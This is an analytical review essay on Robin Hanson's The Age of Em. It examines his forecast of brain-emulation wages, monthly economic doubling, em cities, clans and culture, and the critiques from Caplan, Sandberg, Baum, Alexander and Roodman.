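# Robin Hanson's The Age of Em: a forecast of an economy run by brain emulations

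## What the book assumes and how it forecasts

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* forecasts a society run by software copies of human brains. Hanson, an American economist, calls each copy an em, short for emulation. He uses ordinary physics, economics and other social science to work out how ems would earn a living, house themselves, marry and govern. In the future he describes, billions of ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities and work for wages that barely cover the cost of running them. Their economy doubles about every month, and after a year or two something else replaces it. By then, biological humans have retired, most of them comfortably. Oxford University Press published the hardback in June 2016 and a revised paperback in June 2018, with four new sections, 18% more text and 42% more citations.

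Hanson's training is unusual for an economist. His George Mason University profile, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy, a doctorate in social science, and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, where his work included artificial intelligence. He now teaches economics at George Mason. Since 1988 he has promoted prediction markets, which appear in the book. In these markets, people bet on a question and the price serves as a forecast.

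By 2016, novelists and futurists had argued for decades over whether ems were possible, when they might come, whether they would be conscious, and whether your em would be you. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson sets these questions aside and asks what sort of social world ems would live in. He told Paula Klein in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that he was describing a likely scenario, not advocating it.

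### What an em is

To make an em, engineers would scan a particular human brain, record the features and connections of its cells, and build a computer model that processes signals with the same features and connections. If the model is good enough, it turns incoming signals into outgoing ones in nearly the same way as the original brain. With ears and a mouth, real or virtual, it can talk with people, who can persuade it to do a job.

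Hanson compares making an em to moving an old program to a new computer. One way is to understand what the program does and write a new one that behaves the same. The other is to write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and then run the program unchanged. Making an em applies the second method to a brain, so nobody has to know why all the brain's cells together produce a thought. Hanson told John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that this needs three technologies, none of them good enough yet: cheap, fast computers; brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail; and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. He expected all three within roughly a century.

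Hanson expects the transition to depend on which technology arrives last. If it is cheap computing, he expects a broad transition that people see coming. If it is scanning, people still see the transition coming, but it is narrow. If it is cell models, the transition is narrow and takes the world by surprise, and he therefore recommends speeding up work on cell models.

Some readers will not accept the book's premise. Anders Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, thinks one can make a fairly strong case for brain emulation, but complains that Hanson put too little effort into making it. The book can therefore look as if it assumes something outrageous and deduces the rest. That is a fair description of its method, so nothing in the later chapters makes ems any more likely.

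### The assumptions that carry the forecast

Ems are software, so Hanson assumes that people can copy, store and erase them, and run them fast or slow. The cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, over a range from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. The typical em in the book is a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed. In one day of objective (clock) time, it experiences about 2.7 years of subjective time.

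He also assumes that engineers will be able to copy a mind without understanding its design, so they cannot usefully rebuild it. They can only make "mind tweaks", limited adjustments comparable to the effect of a drug. Because ems keep human habits and desires, including desires that no longer serve any function, Hanson can apply to them what social scientists have learned about human workers, voters and lovers. Sandberg sees this as the reason to study ems, since neuroscience and economics put some limits on what their world could be like, whereas one can say very little about a world of minds that engineers designed from scratch. The forecast becomes less reliable if the tweaks are stronger, because the human evidence then applies less. It also depends on ems arriving before any other AI that can do most human jobs.

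Hanson also assumes that the economy is competitive and lightly regulated. In a conversation with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he explained that theorists look for their keys under the lamppost, where the light is, and that supply and demand give definite answers. Governments acting together could in principle restrict the copying of ems and prevent much of what he predicts, but Hanson argues that this would require intrusive surveillance, which they would find hard to manage. He derives low wages rather than assuming them.

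Hanson fills many of the remaining gaps with two working rules. First, he describes the em world after it has settled down, because a settled state is easier to analyse than a transition. Second, when people do something today for reasons nobody fully understands, he assumes ems will keep doing it. For example, there are several theories of why humans swear, so he assumes ems will swear too.

### From one technology to a whole society

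After setting his assumptions about the technology, Hanson goes through the academic disciplines one at a time. He starts with physics and electrical engineering, where theory is strongest, moves on to economics and business, and finishes with sociology and psychology. In each, he tries to apply only what most specialists already accept. When that doesn't settle a value, he uses the most likely one if it clearly stands out, and otherwise a simple one that makes the analysis easier. He calls the result his baseline scenario, a detailed and internally consistent picture meant as the centre of a cluster of similar futures.

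To keep his forecast consistent, Hanson uses conclusions from one field as assumptions in the next. A person reacts in roughly a tenth of a second, so a kilo-em reacts in a ten-thousandth. Light can travel 15 kilometres and back in that time, so Hanson gives 15 kilometres as the greatest distance at which kilo-ems can meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay. This limit gives ems a reason to live in the same city.

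Hanson's use of research on tiredness is a small example of the softer material. According to a passage in the paperback, which Hanson (2020) reprinted on his blog, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores about 1% a minute. An hour of work therefore lowers performance by about 6%, and six minutes of rest restore it. From this he infers that workers would spend roughly a tenth of the working day on breaks, with no more than an hour or two between them. Employers of humans have to accept these breaks, but an employer of ems can copy a rested worker, give the copy an hour's work, and end or retire it when it tires. So Hanson concludes that firms will design many tasks to take about an hour, and that many spurs, the copies made for one short task, will last about that long. This is an hour of subjective time, which lasts 3.6 seconds for a kilo-em.

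One of the works Hanson cites for the rates, *Momentary work recovery* (Trougakos and Hideg, 2009), is a conceptual chapter that separates respites from chores and discusses how breaks might restore people, so it offers little support for a rate per minute. Hanson later had doubts too. In 2020 he asked his Twitter followers to rate 20 activities by how much a break spent on each would raise their productivity. Even a cluster of well-rated activities reached only half of the maximum, and continuing to work, but on rarer tasks, scored about as well as several of the others. He concluded that people cannot be taking breaks only to recover their productivity. If he is right, the hour-long task might reflect human habit more than any limit of the brain, and employers could select ems who manage longer stretches. The general point, that employers would use fresh copies to avoid paying for rest,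 holds either way.

### How far to trust a forecast like this

Hanson puts the chance that events follow his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. He expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without that condition. Because both figures are minimums, and parts of the analysis might be useful even if the assumptions fail, dividing 10% by 30% doesn't establish a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold. He set a much lower bar for writing the book, telling Horgan that if the future deserves a hundred books, any scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves one.

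Most people who plan with scenarios write several to cover the range of what might happen, and don't treat any one of them as the forecast. Hanson believes that building one straightforward scenario is close to taboo among professional futurists. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute doubts that such a taboo exists in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (2017), his review of the book for the journal *Futures*. In his experience, futurists are open to all sorts of approaches.

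Sandberg discusses a real problem with detailed forecasts. Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, since more things have to be true at once. Psychologists call the mistake of judging the more detailed story more likely the conjunction fallacy. If 66 independent predictions are each 90% likely, the chance that all of them come true is less than one in a thousand, and the book contains far more than 66. Hanson answers that a scenario can guide action without being exactly right, provided the true future resembles it. This seems correct as far as it goes, since a town that prepares for a three-metre flood has not wasted its effort if the water reaches two metres.

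The answer works less well when the errors occur together. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, argues that everything in the book depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory covers that choice. *My Questions For Bryan* reproduces a reply in which Caplan says that if people would copy the most robot-like humans and treat them as slaves, as he expects, then at least 90% of the book's details are wrong. The 90% is a guess, but one wrong assumption early on could make most of the later chapters wrong, and the true future would then be far from the baseline. Sandberg proposes testing how serious this problem is by varying the assumptions a little at a time and looking for the smallest change that overturns the outcome. Hanson makes a start near the end of the book, where he briefly considers variations such as smaller cities, stronger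 world government and a much larger pool of employable humans, but readers can't yet tell from these which of his conclusions are fragile.

Hanson also defends forecasting by citing past successes. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, was right about population, 80% correct on computers and communications, and 50% correct on other technology. When a thousand published technology forecasts were scored, they did significantly better than chance, even 10 to 25 years ahead. Hanson recalls that he and his colleagues on Xanadu, a hypertext project of the 1980s and early 1990s, foresaw key features of the Web. He also credits the engineer John Watkins with a good forecast, made in 1900, of life a century later.

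The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, finds this unconvincing. He objects that, apart from Watkins, these people were looking only ten to thirty years ahead and mostly estimating single numbers. Only Watkins attempted anything like Hanson's portrait of a whole society, and Alexander judged just eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins did best when he predicted devices slightly beyond those of his day, such as a telephone that could reach anywhere in the world. His wrong predictions included strawberries the size of apples, the end of all insects, and an English alphabet without C, X or Q. The alphabet prediction is the most relevant to Hanson's book, because Watkins assumed that people would drop whatever was inefficient, and Hanson often reasons the same way about em institutions.

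Alexander's count is one reader's judgement, and eight out of 28 is acceptable for a forecaster who promises to be useful in 30% of cases. Better evidence is scarce, and *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found little to learn from past forecasts of ten years or more, partly because forecasters had worded them too loosely to score. To his credit, Hanson makes most of his details precise enough to be proved wrong, but not his overall claim, because he gives no test for whether a forecast usefully informs a situation.

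Specialists can already judge whether Hanson has applied their fields properly. He told Klein he hoped experts in each field would read the book and say publicly that it was mostly a reasonable use of their basic results. Baum welcomes the use of social science on a subject previously left to physicists, computer scientists and philosophers. He calls the book by far the most detailed account of an em world and recommends it as a baseline for further study, but he also finds that Hanson misuses some of the literature. For instance, to support the claim that ems would gain from clustering in cities, Hanson cites a press article on the size of Amazon's data centres, which does not show that em cities would be big.

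In *Baum on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that urban economists understand the forces that pull activity together and push it apart. He argues that congestion, one of the main forces against crowding, would shrink greatly among ems who meet in virtual reality, while most of the other forces would remain. This argument is decent, and much better than the citation it replaces.

Baum's other complaint is harder to answer. He suspects that Hanson has built his own hopes into the em world, especially in the pages on prediction markets and on combinatorial auctions, in which people bid for packages of goods as well as single items. Hanson replies that futurists routinely imagine better machines but never better institutions, and that a more competitive world should adopt both. That may be true, but firms already compete today, and Hanson has been urging the use of prediction markets for decades with,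 in Alexander's words, "varying levels of success".

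## Why wages would fall, the economy would double monthly and humans would grow rich

Hanson derives his best-known forecasts from supply and demand alone, without assuming any new institutions. Good workers are expensive today because they are scarce. Once an employer can copy a good worker like a file, good workers are no longer scarce, but the computers that run the copies still are.

### Wages near the cost of hardware

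Hanson first worked out how copying would affect pay in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he called ems uploads. He imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether more copies of her exist. Someone offers to lend a new copy the price of its computer. She agrees if the copy could repay the loan from its earnings and still find life worth living. The extra lawyer pushes fees down a little, but another copy may still be worth making, and then another. Copying stops when pay has fallen to about the lowest income that any such lawyer will accept. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, many of the earlier ones have lost their work, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of one woman. Pay would fall this far even if most ems refused to copy themselves, provided a few agreed.

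In a Gizmodo interview, Hanson said an em's wage has to cover three things: the rent and running costs of its hardware, its share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the same kind of job. The training share is small because the cost is spread over many copies. If it costs $1 million to train one em and the firm makes 100,000 copies, each copy has to earn back $10. Competition matters because a clan with no rival could limit its own numbers and keep its wages high.

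Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful mind tweaks. Pairing each person with each tweak gives a million different workers, so few jobs would have only one suitable candidate. At the top of this wage range, an em would spend only a quarter of its pay on staying alive, so "subsistence" is a loose term for it.

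Caplan, who disputes much of the book, wrote on Econlib, an economics website, that he and Hanson had come to agree almost completely that intelligent machines would earn only their subsistence. It makes little difference whether an em owns itself or belongs to someone else, since whoever collects the surplus has the same reason to make another copy.

Labour's share of world income could rise even as each wage falls, because firms would use cheap labour in place of other things. Suppose a firm pays ten people $60,000 each and spends $400,000 on equipment and land, so labour is 60% of its costs. If ems cost $600 each and the firm hires 2,000 of them, its wage bill is $1.2 million, or 75% of the total if its other spending stays the same. The share rises in this way only if hiring grows by a larger factor than wages fall, and in this example hiring rises 200-fold while wages fall 100-fold.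 The ems themselves would keep little of the money, since most of a subsistence wage goes to whoever owns the computers, power stations and cooling pipes.

Enforced limits on copying would prevent all of this. If governments capped the number of ems, employers would have to bid for the existing ones, and pay could stay far above running costs. Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) that only "global and draconian" enforcement would work, because cheap machine workers would be valuable enough to create a huge black market. He accepts that minimum-wage laws could also raise pay, though a country that passed one alone would risk losing work to its neighbours. The wage forecast therefore depends partly on whether governments cooperate, which we can't predict from supply and demand.

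### Why growth would speed up

Hanson points out in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that factories today can double their stock of machines in weeks or months, but the number of human workers grows slowly, and machines are little use without workers. In a standard growth model where wages make up two-thirds of income, roughly their share in rich countries, doubling all machines and buildings without adding workers raises output by only about 26%. A modern economy therefore has to grow mainly through innovation.

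If factories can also make the workers, doubling the capital doubles the workforce, so output doubles too. Economists call this an AK model because output equals the capital stock K multiplied by a constant A. If the economy reinvests a fraction s of its output and a fraction d of its capital wears out in each period, capital grows at the rate sA − d as long as nothing else runs short. How fast the economy can grow then depends on how quickly factories can produce the equivalent of themselves.

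Hanson says in the book that em speed should not much increase growth. An em's cost rises with its speed, so the hardware for one em at a thousand times human speed could instead run a thousand ems at human speed, which would do about as much work. Physical processes such as concrete setting also take just as long however fast the builder thinks. Alexander's summary in *Book Review*, however, counts labour that runs at a thousand times human speed among the reasons for the boom.

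Hanson seems to have changed his mind about how much factory-made labour alone can speed up growth. In IEEE Spectrum he wrote that making and retiring machine workers as needed could easily double or quadruple growth rates, and he relied on falling computer prices and faster innovation in computing for the rest. The book also mentions stronger competition and the greater importance of computers, but relies mainly on the factories. They would have to account for most of a very large increase, since a doubling time of one month is 180 times shorter than one of 15 years.

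The world economy now doubles roughly every 15 years, which means it grows about 4.7% a year. If it doubled every month, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year and nearly 17-million-fold in two. When a reader asked what this output would consist of, Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication.

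### Where the one-month figure comes from

Hanson chose a doubling time of one month after making two estimates, the more direct of which comes from manufacturing. Machine shops and factories take about one to three months to make machines equal in quantity, quality, variety and value to the ones they contain. Systems designed decades ago to copy themselves almost fully would have taken 6 to 12 months to do so. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own components in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. Hanson concludes that today's manufacturing technology could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months.

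These figures leave out the inputs that the machines can't make themselves. A printer that can print half of its own parts still can't print its motors and electronics, which are harder to make than plastic brackets. A machine shop buys its steel, power and control chips, and an em economy would consist largely of chips. The time a workshop takes to duplicate its lathes is therefore closer to a lower limit on the whole economy's doubling time than to an estimate of it.

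Hanson's other estimate comes from history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, begun in 1998 and revised in 2000, he fitted a few periods of steady exponential growth to 54 estimates of world product spanning two million years. He tried one curve that adds the periods together and another, which he prefers, that lets each transition be sharp or gradual. He then estimated how fast the economy would grow in the next period if growth sped up by as much as it had in earlier transitions.

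| Period | Doubling time, preferred curve | Doubling time, simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Early industry | (no separate period) | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Next period | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 18 days to 4 years |

Hanson called his preferred curve's result a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision depends on the choice of curve. The simple sum fits the same data almost as well, with a total squared error less than 10% larger, and it allows a next doubling time of anything from 18 days to four years. It also did better when he tested both curves using only data up to 1900. World product grew 37-fold over the next century, while the simple sum gave 35-fold and the preferred curve 22-fold.

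The preferred curve also assumes that the industrial economy is still speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years, but there has been no sign of this. World product took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, according to figures in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson started from a doubling time of 15 years instead, and said that a 60- to 250-fold jump would cut it to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, so one month is within the range but near the fast end.

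Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, objects more basically that Hanson gives no theoretical reason for his curve. Taken literally, the curve implies that the seeds of farming and industry were already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, each at its own fixed rate, and took different lengths of time to become visible. In Roodman's own model, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small ripples on one accelerating curve. If he is right, there are no separate jumps from which to predict the size of the next one. His model doesn't predict steady growth either, since its median path reaches infinite output in 2047. That is physically impossible, and Roodman takes the result as a hint that the world economy is less stable than it has seemed over the past two centuries.

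*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) gives Hanson better support by explaining why growth stopped accelerating. It argues that for most of the past 10,000 years, extra output led to more people as well as more capital and technology, which raised output further. This feedback ended when richer families began having fewer children. Ems would restore it, since an economy that made more hardware could run more workers. This is a good reason to expect much faster growth from ems, but not specifically a doubling time of one month. Davidson's threshold for "explosive" growth is 30% a year, at which an economy takes over two and a half years to double.

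### Caplan's objection

Caplan calls monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". In his June 2016 critique on Econlib, he argues that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow such an economy, including zoning, regulation, natural resources and suitable locations. If ems were bad at even one crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual pace. He also argues that almost all fantastic claims are false, so a forecast like this starts with a probability near zero, and he finds both of Hanson's estimates too flimsy to raise it much. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate.

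Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed those eras, but people eventually overcame them, and the book is mainly about what happens after the obstacles to an em economy are gone. He adds that the first city or nation to remove them might quickly dominate the world, so each has a strong reason to try. The arithmetic supports him, because a city that began with a thousandth of world output and doubled it every month would match today's world economy in ten months.

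In his reply to Hanson, Caplan says that monthly doubling would require overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He can believe in a 1% chance that ems will appear within a century. If ems do appear, he considers one in a million a generous probability for monthly doubling, and he predicts that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him. He later wrote on Econlib that the world economy will never double even in a year, whatever happens with AI. In the comments, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked which bottleneck no amount of technology could double in a year, a fair question that Caplan doesn't answer in his list.

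One in a million is too low. As Hanson notes in *Caplan Debate Status*, growth rates have twice jumped more than fifty-fold, and Caplan seems to accept that standard models allow much faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. But Caplan is right that bottlenecks matter more as growth speeds up. In an AK economy, all essential inputs have to double together. If one of them takes two years to double and has no substitute, the whole economy will soon take two years to double too.

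Engineers could settle much of this disagreement now, before ems exist. For each main input to computing, such as chip factories, power stations and refined metals, they could estimate how long the equipment would take to reproduce itself if skilled labour were almost free and permits were immediate. If every estimate were about a month, Hanson's figure would look reasonable. If chip factories needed three years whatever anyone did, monthly doubling would be wrong, but Caplan would be wrong too, because an economy that doubles every three years grows about five times as fast as today's. A doubling time in that middle range looks more likely than either man's position. A survey could test Caplan's claim about growth economists more cheaply, though it would only measure opinion.

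### What happens to humans

Humans could not live on em wages, because food and housing cost far more than an em's share of a computer. Human wages might not fall until late. In Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first do only a few jobs and make human labour more valuable, so human wages rise. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers. Some people might still earn well by serving rich clients who insist on a human.

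Humans would grow rich because they own everything the em economy starts from. Hanson expects people who own real estate, or businesses that build and supply the machines, to see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. If the economy doubled every month, $10,000 invested this way would become about $41 million in a year, so even a person with modest savings could retire comfortably.

A person with no savings would get nothing from this process. Most people own little besides their ability to earn a wage, so without charity or insurance they might starve even as the economy boomed. Hanson has long urged people to insure against this and has proposed a way to do it.

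Hanson's scheme starts with a definition of the disaster, such as a fall in labour force participation from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, before a set date. A fund then buys a broad mix of global shares, bonds and property, and splits it into two kinds of claim. Workers buy the kind that pays out the assets if the disaster happens by that date, and investors buy the kind that pays out if it doesn't. Since the fund already holds the assets, no insurer can go bankrupt when everyone claims at once. The price of the workers' claim, as a share of the price of the assets, also gives a running forecast of the disaster's probability. Hanson admits that current regulations may prevent the sale of such claims to workers.

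Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% annual risk of loss would cost about $300 a year. That buys a single payment of $30,000, or one year's pay. The payment would be plenty if invested in an economy that doubled every month, but it would soon run out if growth were closer to what Caplan expects. People who doubt the growth forecast would need many times as much cover.

Humans' shares, land and insurance claims depend on ems continuing to respect human property. Hanson compares humans to today's retirees, whom workers generally don't kill or rob for their savings. Robbing retirees would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone else relies on, and many workers have ties to retirees. Retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways, so working ems would have reasons to keep the rules that protect both retired ems and humans.

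Caplan answers in his Econlib critique that ems live through millennia in one human year, so even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%. If n generations carry the same independent risk, the chance that at least one of them seizes human property is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. This is 39% for 100 generations, which at 25 years each take 2,500 years, consistent with Caplan's "millennia". But a kilo-em, the typical em in the book, experiences only 1,000 years in a calendar year. That is 40 generations, which gives a risk of 18% per year, or 33% over a two-year em era. Hanson also expects ems to stay competitive for up to a few subjective centuries. If a generation lasted 200 years, there would be five in a calendar year and the risk would be 2.5%.

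The 0.5% is a guess, and the generations may not be independent. If the first few generations built courts that protected human property well, later ones would probably inherit them, and the total risk would be lower than the formula gives. Caplan expects the risk to rise instead, as ems develop their own identity and come to see humans as a small, rich group that contributes nothing. For human societies, 0.5% would be very low. With 25-year generations it means one expropriation every 5,000 years on average, and few propertied classes have kept their wealth for a tenth of that time. So although Caplan's 40% is too high for ems running at the book's typical speed, the danger he describes is real. He doesn't expect it to happen, because he thinks people would choose docile ems.

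Hanson did not dispute the calculation in his reply, *Caplan on Age of Em*. He wrote that Caplan had mistaken "a reasonable hope" for reassurance. Hanson said he could offer few guarantees and could say little about what would happen to humans after the em era, which lasts a year or two in his forecast.

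## How emulations would work and live, and whether that life is good

Hanson expects humans to live far from the em cities, and most of the book is about the ems. Many of his predictions about them follow from their ability to run faster or slower and to copy themselves.

### Speed and class

Because the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, an hour of its experience costs about the same at any speed. But as Katja Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, a slow em needs as much memory as a fast one to store its mind, so below a certain speed memory becomes the main cost and slowing down further saves little. From the prices of memory and computing, Hanson estimated that the slowest ems would run at about one ten-billionth of human speed, though the true figure could be thousands of times higher or lower. An em that had run at that speed since the beginning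 of the universe would have experienced about a year.

Employers would pay for faster ems when the extra speed was worth the money. Managers would run fast because a fast boss can coordinate more subordinates, and a team that fell behind on a project could speed up to catch up with the others. Hanson expects the typical em to be a kilo-em, partly because slower ems would see their jobs change before their careers ended. A kilo-em would experience a century-long career in about five weeks, during which the economy would double roughly once. An em at human speed would live through 1,200 doublings in a century and would have to keep retraining.

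Hanson expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so within a few subjective centuries an em could no longer compete with younger ones. It would then end or retire to a slower, cheaper speed. In *Book Review*, Alexander imagines an em with $10 in savings when a year at human speed costs $100. At a thousandth of human speed, it needs only 10 cents a year, which a 1% return would cover indefinitely. If the economy doubled every month, the same $10 could earn enough to run the em at close to human speed, but it would still be about a thousand times slower than the workers around it. Hanson told Fitch that such retirees would be like ghosts, obsessed with the past and easy to ignore. They would depend on em civilisation lasting, and if the em era lasted two years, an em at a thousandth of human speed would experience less than 18 hours of it.

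Hanson therefore expects speed to mark class, with faster ems having higher status. Ems would cluster at certain speeds, each about eight times the one below. Each speed would have its own culture, since a new style of music could come and go among fast ems before slow ones had heard a song. Elections would need new rules, because under "one em, one vote" a faction could buy a million votes by running a million ems at a thousandth of human speed, for the cost of running one kilo-em. Hanson thinks votes weighted by speed might work, although officials would have to monitor ems closely to know how fast each one ran.

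### Hot cities and virtual offices

Kilo-ems, which run 1,000 times faster than humans, can meet without noticeable delay only if they are within about 15 kilometres of each other. Light takes at least 37 milliseconds to travel from New York to London and back, which feels like 37 seconds to a kilo-em. A one-hour flight would feel like 42 days. Ems could travel as data instead, but they would be cautious, because a thief who copied a mind in transit could enslave or torture the copy.

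Hanson concludes that most ems would live in a few very dense cities. Cooling pipes would fill about half of each city's volume, carrying icy slurry in and nearly boiling water out, and the hardware could be as hot as the outgoing water. Most ems would work and relax in virtual reality. Their surroundings could include sunlit towers and green boulevards, because simulating scenery takes little computing power compared with running a mind. But a virtual bartender who could hold a real conversation might need as much hardware as the customer.

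Caplan doubts that cities would grow. He says that telecommuting has changed them little so far, and that virtual people would lose most of their social reasons for living near each other. Hanson replies in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that virtual meetings would be nearly as good as real ones, but only at short distances, and that perhaps 20% of ems would do physical work.

Physics sets the delay, but ems could choose how fast to run. At ten times human speed, they could hold meetings across 1,500 kilometres, and an hour of their work would cost no more than at higher speeds. They would accept crowding only if finishing sooner was worth a lot, as it would be in an economy that doubled every month, where a month's delay would be very expensive. If the economy doubled every few years, ems would have less reason to run so fast or live so close together.

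### Copies that last a day

Employers would use spurs mainly because workers who live full lives spend much of their time not working. Suppose an em works 12 hours of each subjective day and spends the other 12 sleeping and relaxing. Each hour of work then takes two hours of hardware time. Now suppose the em makes 100 spurs every morning, copies that each work for 12 hours and then end. The original and the copies together use 1,224 hours of hardware time and do 1,212 hours of work, so an hour of work takes little more than an hour of hardware time. If the working day is eight hours, the same method cuts the hardware time per hour of work almost to a third. Hanson estimates a saving of "a factor of two or three".

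The disadvantage is that nobody remembers what the copies learned. This matters little to a surgeon whose patients change every day, but it matters more to the many workers who gradually get to know their customers and tools. In Hanson's example of a compromise, a plumber makes 100 copies for the day's jobs and continues as the one who had the most useful day. Spurs could also keep secrets. An em who wanted to prove a claim without revealing the evidence could put a copy of itself in a sealed room with a copy of the listener. The listener's copy would hear everything, send out a single yes or no, and end. Hanson expects most ems at any one time to be spurs.

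Hanson expects ems to treat ending a spur as a question of "Do I want to remember this?", though many readers would call it killing. The original is still alive and has lost only the memory of an afternoon, like someone who can't remember last night's party. Alexander points out that the forecast doesn't require this view to be correct. If some productive people hold it, they will volunteer to be copied for such jobs and outcompete those who don't. The forecast does require spurs to stay willing until the end, which is harder than agreeing at the start. Employers would soon learn from the first few copies whether they stay willing, and could offer slow retirement to those who changed their minds.

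### Clans

An employer who can hire a copy of almost anyone will usually choose the best. Hanson expects about 1,000 clans to earn most of the wages, with members as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists or heads of state. Members of a clan would share a name, a personality and all their memories up to the moment they were copied, so he expects ems to trust their clans more than humans trust their families. A clan could invest, bargain over wages and take political positions as a unit. If courts made it liable for what its members did, it would have good reason to watch them. It could also use what it knew about millions of very similar lives to give members personal advice, for example by telling them how often copies of one person had been happy with copies of another.

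This trust could cause trouble. Clan members who favoured one another at work would do more damage than human relatives do, and shifting alliances of clans might dominate city politics and spend heavily on lobbying. It is also uncertain whether copies would trust one another. Hanson told Fitch that he had struggled to predict how ems would feel about their own copies, because no present relationship is much like it. Copies might become rivals, and he suggests that clans would try to prevent this by keeping members from seeing one another and having them receive advice through a voice in the ear. Identical twins raised together are probably the nearest evidence, but they don't usually compete for the same job with the same skills and experience.

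### Forager and farmer values

Hanson bases his forecast of em culture on a theory of history. Foragers lived in bands of roughly 20 to 50, shared large game and resisted anyone who boasted or gave orders. About 10,000 years ago, farming brought more property, war, social classes and dull work, none of which came naturally to foragers. In Hanson's account, farming societies used religion and pressure to conform to make people accept these changes. Industry later made people rich enough to ignore much of that pressure, and they drifted back towards forager values such as leisure, tolerance and sexual freedom. The workplace is an exception, because employees now accept more ranking and supervision than most farmers would have.

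Surveys of national values fit this account. People in poor countries value religion, marriage, hard work and obedience to authority more than people in rich countries do, and value self-direction and pleasure less. Since ems would earn little more than subsistence, Hanson expects them to return to farmer values, except in their attitudes to sex. He expects selection to have a similar effect, because he finds that productive people today are more often religious, married and conscientious.

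Caplan objected on Econlib that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated, since richer people tend to be more liberal on social questions and more conservative on economic ones. Hanson answered that he had meant differences between nations and had explained this in the book. The reply is fair, but national averages are weak evidence about ems. Poor countries also have less schooling and more disease than rich ones, and nobody knows which of these differences produces their values. Ems, by contrast, would be highly skilled and never physically ill.

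The prediction that ems would work long hours is more secure, because employers could copy people who like working. Hanson expects perhaps 12 hours of work per subjective day, or 72 hours in a six-day week. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked about that much between 1820 and 1850, averaging 68 to 75 hours a week, according to figures he gives in *Caplan on Age of Em*.

### Would owners rule by fear?

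Hanson thinks that most ems would be glad to exist. They would be poor, but would never have to suffer hunger, illness, dirt or physical pain. Most would love their jobs. They would also remember plenty of recent leisure, because employers would copy them when they were rested. He also argues that this world does well if judged by how many creatures find their lives worth living.

Caplan thinks an em's life would be "hard, if not hellish" if ems could feel anything. In a reply to Hanson on slavery, he argues that most humans would not regard ems as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would also choose which brains to copy, and could pick docile people. He believes that, law and morality aside, employers avoid treating workers as slaves only because they can't tell what each worker is capable of. With ems, they could find out by giving a few dozen copies a life-or-death reason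 to excel, then threaten every other copy with terrible pain if it did worse.

Hanson argues that slavery would seldom be profitable, though he does not claim it would disappear. An owner would save only the small difference between a subsistence wage and the cost of running the em. Hanson also notes in *The Future of Slavery* that past slave owners relied on pain for simple work such as rowing, mining and picking cotton. In skilled and household jobs, they more often let slaves make decisions and keep some of their earnings, and some slaves eventually bought their freedom. Since most em jobs would be complex, he expects wages or debts to motivate ems better than slavery would.

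Hanson made a serious mistake when he wrote that slaves were about 10% of the population of the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), the economic historian Bradley Hansen points out that the share ranged from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. The correction weakens Hanson's suggestion that slavery usually stays marginal, but doesn't affect his point about skilled work.

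Hanson explains in *Oarsman Pay Parable* why harsh punishment works badly in complex jobs. If a galley's owner can see only how long a voyage took, he can't tell laziness from bad weather, and he will often punish crews who rowed hard. Testing copies of an oarsman would show the owner how strong the oarsman is, but not what the weather was on a given day. Angry workers can also do damage that nobody traces to them, and frightened ones think less clearly.

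Copying weakens this argument more than Hanson admits. For office work, an employer who doubted a result could give the same task to ten fresh copies, offer them a large reward, and see how much better they did. Checking one task in a hundred this way would raise the hardware bill by about a tenth. Sabotage would be risky too, because any unusual opportunity could be a simulation designed to test loyalty, and Hanson expects ems to suspect this.

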